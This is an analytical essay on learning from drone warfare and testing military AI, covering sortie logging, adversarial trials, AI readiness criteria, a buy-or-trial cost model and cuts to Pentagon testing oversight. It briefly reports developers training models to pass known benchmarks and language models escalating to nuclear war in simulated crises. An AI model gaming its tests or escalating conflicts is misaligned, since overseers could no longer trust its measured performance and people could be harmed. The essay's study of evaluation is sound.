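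Zagorodnyuk accepts the sceptics' point that armies still need artillery and armour, but calls it "beside the point", because earlier revolutions did not make all older weapons redundant either. That is historically fair, but it makes his claim harder to refute, because evidence that tanks are still useful would not count against it. He also rejects the idea that drones are a "poor man's airpower" for countries without a modern air force. He concedes that Ukraine turned to drones because it could not contest the air conventionally and was short of infantry, but argues that the resulting methods are useful to richer armies. He cites the trouble that Iran's drones gave American and Gulf forces, which is good evidence that rich militaries need better defences against drones but weaker evidence that they should fight as Ukraine does.

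His own test, whether armies that use the old methods become uncompetitive, is more useful than counting weapons. The defeat of the American brigade in the Bavarian exercise suggests a revolution. Ukraine's successful attacks are harder to classify. Bolton and Nagl describe how Ukrainian mechanised troops surprised Russia in the Kursk region in August 2024 by combining electronic warfare, massed drones and movement. In early 2026 a Ukrainian regimental commander said that two battalions had broken 10 to 12 kilometres into Russian lines after a wave of 200 to 300 drones had searched the area for targets. The Lowy Institute treats this as a fundamental change in combined arms. A gradualist could call it the same combined arms, with drones doing some of the work of artillery and scouts.

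Zagorodnyuk grants that people rarely recognise such revolutions while they are happening. The dispute matters less for some spending decisions than for others. Bolton and Nagl say the war has reinforced the old principle of letting junior leaders decide how to carry out their orders, and they want the US Army to change its doctrine, organisation and training as it buys drones. The Breaking Defense opinion article *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war* goes further and argues that buying drones without Ukraine's ability to adapt them misses the point. Its authors run a company that brings Ukrainian technology to American customers, so they gain if the Pentagon looks to Ukraine, but they do not simply advise buying more.

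The two sides differ most over what a military should give up. If drones have changed war as much as Zagorodnyuk believes, cutting some expensive aircraft or ships to pay for them could be wise. If Biddle is right, the same cuts would remove strength that a skilled military could still use. Making those cuts now is risky while the question is unsettled, but spending on pilots, communications and defences against drones will be useful whichever side is right.

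## How can a military learn more from a weapon's first use?

Some of these spending disputes continue because armies rarely publish the records that could settle them. Armies can't run a battle as a controlled experiment, but they can collect much better evidence from one at little cost.

### Recording every attempt

The cheapest improvement is to log every sortie, including the failures, and note the stage at which each one ended. In the invented example, two very different drones both had a success rate of 9.6%. After 1,000 sorties each, their logs would look like this:

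| How the sortie ended | First drone, poorly supported | Second drone, excellent crews |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to launch or fly properly | 200 | 500 |
| Lost its radio link | 480 | 100 |
| Found no target | 128 | 80 |
| Missed | 96 | 224 |
| Hit | 96 | 96 |

The first army should improve its radio links before it changes the drone. The second should look for a better aircraft, because its crews already do their part well. The Ault Report analyzed the Sparrow missile's performance stage by stage, but the drone wars since 2020 have produced a lot of video and little public data of this kind.

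Logs also have gaps, because a pilot who loses video often can't tell whether a jammer or a hill cut the link, and crews who earn credit for hits have a reason to leave out failures. Control software could record much of the missing information automatically, and analysts could compare it with the records of nearby jamming units.

A military that uses targeting software needs to record what the software proposed, which proposals reviewers rejected, how long each review took and what was actually at the site. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, and officers put the error rate at 10%. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Investigators with access to such records could check these figures.

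### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Combat logs show how a weapon performed against the enemy it faced. To estimate how it will perform against the next enemy, testers can give an opposing team jammers and decoys and let the team change them between rounds. The first round resembles the weapon's first use in combat. Later rounds matter more for a large purchase because they test whether the weapon still works once the enemy understands it.

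Simulation can't replace real-world testing, according to the engineering professor Mary Cummings. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she argues that AI weapons will share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including hidden faults and poor handling of uncertainty. Car makers found many hidden faults only by driving on real roads, so she wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI and agree on standard tests.

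Self-driving companies have typically started on closed tracks, moved to public roads with a safety driver, and then removed the driver in a limited area. A weapon could similarly go from a test range to a contest with an opposing team, then to one trained unit at the front, and finally to the whole army. Faults would appear while few people depended on the weapon.

The comparison with cars is limited because a car covers the same streets thousands of times, and other drivers don't study it for weaknesses and change their behaviour to defeat it. A good result at one stage is therefore a weaker guide to the next for an army than for a car company. Countries would also find it hard to agree on international test standards, since a thorough test shows an enemy where to attack. Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but test ranges could show whether newer models have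 overcome its faults.

AI weapons need new tests after each software update, because a version that recognises more vehicles overall may do worse in snow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making repeated benchmark tests a formal part of defence testing. Testers should keep some cases secret, since a developer who knows all of them can train the model to pass without making it better in combat.

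### Who does the testing?

After the Gulf War, the US Army lowered its own estimates of the Patriot's success as outsiders examined them. In the 1980s, Army officials allegedly misled Congress about the Bradley fighting vehicle, and lawmakers responded in 1986 by making the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for live-fire tests, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

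Testers may be only partly independent. An analyst points out in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that the troops who carry out the tests still answer to their own service, whose leaders often want the weapon. Similarly, Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks for commercial AI, so the sellers assess their own products.

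Testers also help more if they join a programme early, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon require this, along with repeated testing and steady input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not acted on any of them, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

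### Readiness levels for AI

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* would add five criteria to the nine-level technology readiness scale, and AI would have to meet a minimum standard on each:

| Criterion | What assessors would ask |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to the commander's goals and limits, such as no-strike zones? |
| Justified confidence | Do tests in varied and hostile conditions give good reason to trust it? |
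| Governance | Who monitors it, controls new versions and can shut it down? |
| Data readiness | Do its training and test data match the conditions it will meet? |
| Human readiness | Do operators know its limits, and do they have tactics for using it? |

The last two criteria would catch problems that the old scale misses. A drone trained only on summer images would score low for winter use, and Maven's first algorithms in Ukraine, which could not handle snow, presumably would have too. The Shadow drone could have passed a hardware test but failed on human readiness, because helicopter crews could not use it without neglecting their own sensors. Commanders could still field a low-scoring system in an emergency, but they would know its weaknesses.

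The proposal shows that existing tools, such as simulators, data checks and training records, could supply much of the evidence. It doesn't report a trial on any real system, so nobody has shown that two teams would give the same system the same scores, or that high scores predict good results in combat. The paper sets no general pass marks. It also acknowledges that judgements about alignment and human readiness are partly subjective and that governance checks can become box-ticking. An army could test the scheme by having two teams score several systems before deployment and comparing the scores with combat logs.

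### Buy now or run a trial?

Testing takes time, and a weapon may be useful right away. Another invented example shows how to weigh testing against immediate use. A weapon costs 10 and is worth 25 if it is good and nothing if it isn't. The chance that it is good is 0.44, the estimate from the earlier example after a badly integrated weapon failed.

- Buying now gains 0.44 × 25 − 10 = 1 on average.
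- A trial that costs 1 and settles the question, followed by a purchase only if the weapon is good, gains 0.44 × (25 − 10) − 1 = 5.6.

The trial does better because 56% of the time it avoids spending 10 on a dud. If waiting reduces a good weapon's value by *d*, the trial gains 5.6 − 0.44*d*. That gain stays above 1 until *d* reaches about 10.5, or 42% of the weapon's value.

How long an army can test a weapon depends on how quickly the weapon goes out of date. If the weapon's value is spread evenly over five years, the army can test it for about two years. If a new jammer will make it useless after one year, the army can test it for about five months.

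The army's starting belief matters as well:

| Chance the weapon is good | Gain from buying now | Gain from a trial, no delay | Delay cost at which the trial stops being the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (failed with good integration) | −5.5, so better not to buy | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.44 (failed with poor integration) | 1 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.86 (succeeded against a strong enemy) | 11.5 | 11.9 | 0.5 |

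A follow-up trial is worth the most when a weapon was poorly integrated and failed, because the evidence is then ambiguous. When a weapon has succeeded against a strong enemy, a trial is a mistake if it causes more than a minimal delay.

The calculation assumes that the army must buy everything or nothing, cannot recover money spent on a dud, cares only about the average result, and can learn for certain from a trial whether the weapon works. The last assumption is the most generous to the trial. If a good weapon passed only 80% of the time and a dud passed 20%, the trial's gain would fall from 5.6 to about 3.2, still more than the gain from buying now.

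An army can also avoid the all-or-nothing choice by sending a small batch to one unit and using combat as the trial, roughly as Ukraine does with cheap drones. The Carnegie Endowment advises the Pentagon to discard failures quickly. *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns against both overestimating and underestimating AI. It recommends introducing AI in phases with continuous assessment, building an independent technical team inside the Pentagon to check vendors' claims, and training senior officials to judge those claims.

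The article also shows how a test can underrate a system. Several studies had found that off-the-shelf language models escalated unpredictably in simulated crises, often to nuclear war. In the article's experiment, adding simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced this escalation. That doesn't make the models safe advisers, but the earlier studies had tested them without the adjustments a careful user would make, much as militaries often use a new weapon in combat before they have proper training or tactics for it.

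### The dispute over Pentagon testing

Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) treats delay as the greater danger. It lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also sets a goal of putting new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy still calls for evidence from continuous field experiments, with operator feedback "within days not years".

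Complaints about delay are largely fair. Kane and Chaudhry, who defend testing, report that certifying software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while AI models now change every few months. No Pentagon decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported getting this approval in under six months. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns against treating useful AI tools like science experiments and argues that moving AI leadership into the research office would add bureaucracy.

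Officials make a weaker argument when they use the Iran campaign to show that the question of testing Maven is settled. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress in May that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley, 2026). Maven's speed in the campaign doesn't show how many of its identifications were correct.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to go. Their case depends on separating security approval, which tests whether software would endanger the network it runs on, from capability evaluation, which tests whether the software does what its maker claims and when it fails. They would speed up security approval by granting provisional approvals, but keep capability evaluation independent however fast approval becomes. They also want Congress to pay for testing centres at universities and federally funded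 research centres. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* also identifies poor evaluation as the core problem in rapid adoption.

They add that testing can speed up adoption, because soldiers bypass tools they don't trust. Blind trust is also dangerous. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq, operating largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had learned to trust the system unconditionally. But the Patriot had been tested for decades, so testing the weapon was evidently not enough without also testing how crews behaved when it was wrong.

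Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI. By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. It had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so there is little public evidence that removing barriers has produced the promised speed.

On the invented figures, a model that will be out of date in six months could justify about 11 weeks of testing, well over 30 days. A model that had already performed well in a similar task would justify much less. A single deadline for every use therefore makes little sense, especially since the harm from a failure would be very different for an office assistant and a program that proposes targets.

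### What has happened to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because of the M16's failures in Vietnam. Hegseth said the May 2025 cuts to the office would save $300 million a year and remove redundant functions that the law did not require, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

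GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the office with less capacity to oversee tests:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per authorised post | About 2 | Nearly 4 |

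The shorter list is only a rough measure of the damage, since the office dropped some programmes because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, gives different totals but a similar fall, from 251 to 152.

For drones, the loss of expertise may matter more than the number of staff. Employees told GAO of gaps in electronic warfare, which has determined whether many drones work in Ukraine. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended. By February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Employees feared that the services could use this route to avoid testing.

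GAO did not report any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Such cases would take time to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to find them. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027.

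On 30 July 2026 the office also removed the public links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for future reports, but foreign intelligence services have had years to copy the old ones. POGO found that the files still opened on 17 August for anyone with the direct address, and it says the removal appears to break laws that require public reports. Removing the links mainly makes it harder for the public and outside researchers to compare a weapon's test results with its combat record.

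### Can a military measure its ability to adapt?

Many people who have studied Ukraine think other armies should copy its ability to adapt and worry less about which drones it uses. Nora Bensahel, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Army Times that militaries have to train for a particular kind of war years in advance and that "the odds are you're going to be wrong". On this view, even a perfect evaluation of today's drone has limited value, because both the drone and the jammers it faces will soon change.

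This argument is persuasive, but testing is still necessary. Ukrainian units adapt quickly because they constantly see at the front what has stopped working. An army at peace has to create that feedback through tests and exercises. It also needs pilots, workshops and factories before it has much to adapt.

Adaptability is harder to measure than equipment. The US military tracks how many people, vehicles and trained units it has, but Bensahel says these figures "can't tell you anything about adaptability". Bensahel looks at whether doctrine, technology and leadership change as conditions do, and stresses leaders' willingness to try things that may fail. Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer, says organisations store huge amounts of information but struggle to turn it into knowledge that troops use, so collecting lessons is no longer the main difficulty.

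Hegseth's strategy orders officials to track how quickly AI projects reach users, how often people use them and how they affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on usage and effect. Speed and usage are easy to count but can mislead, because a unit can adopt a poor tool quickly and people may use a tool because their budget depends on it. The strategy adds to that pressure by ordering a funding review of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI.

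The time a unit takes to recover from a setback would be a better measure. In the invented example, halving the radio link's reliability cut the better army's success rate from 26% to 13%. Organisers of an exercise could make such a change without warning and record how long each unit took to get back to 26%. Past wars allow rough comparisons. Israeli tank crews needed four or five days to make the Sagger manageable in 1973. The US Navy took about four years to show in combat that it had overcome its missile problems, partly because the bombing pause gave it no earlier chance.

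Repeating the exercise with different surprises would show whether a unit had learned to adapt or had only learned to solve one problem. But it would test only surprises the organisers could think of, and a unit that recovers from a new jammer in two days may take much longer to accept that its whole plan is wrong.
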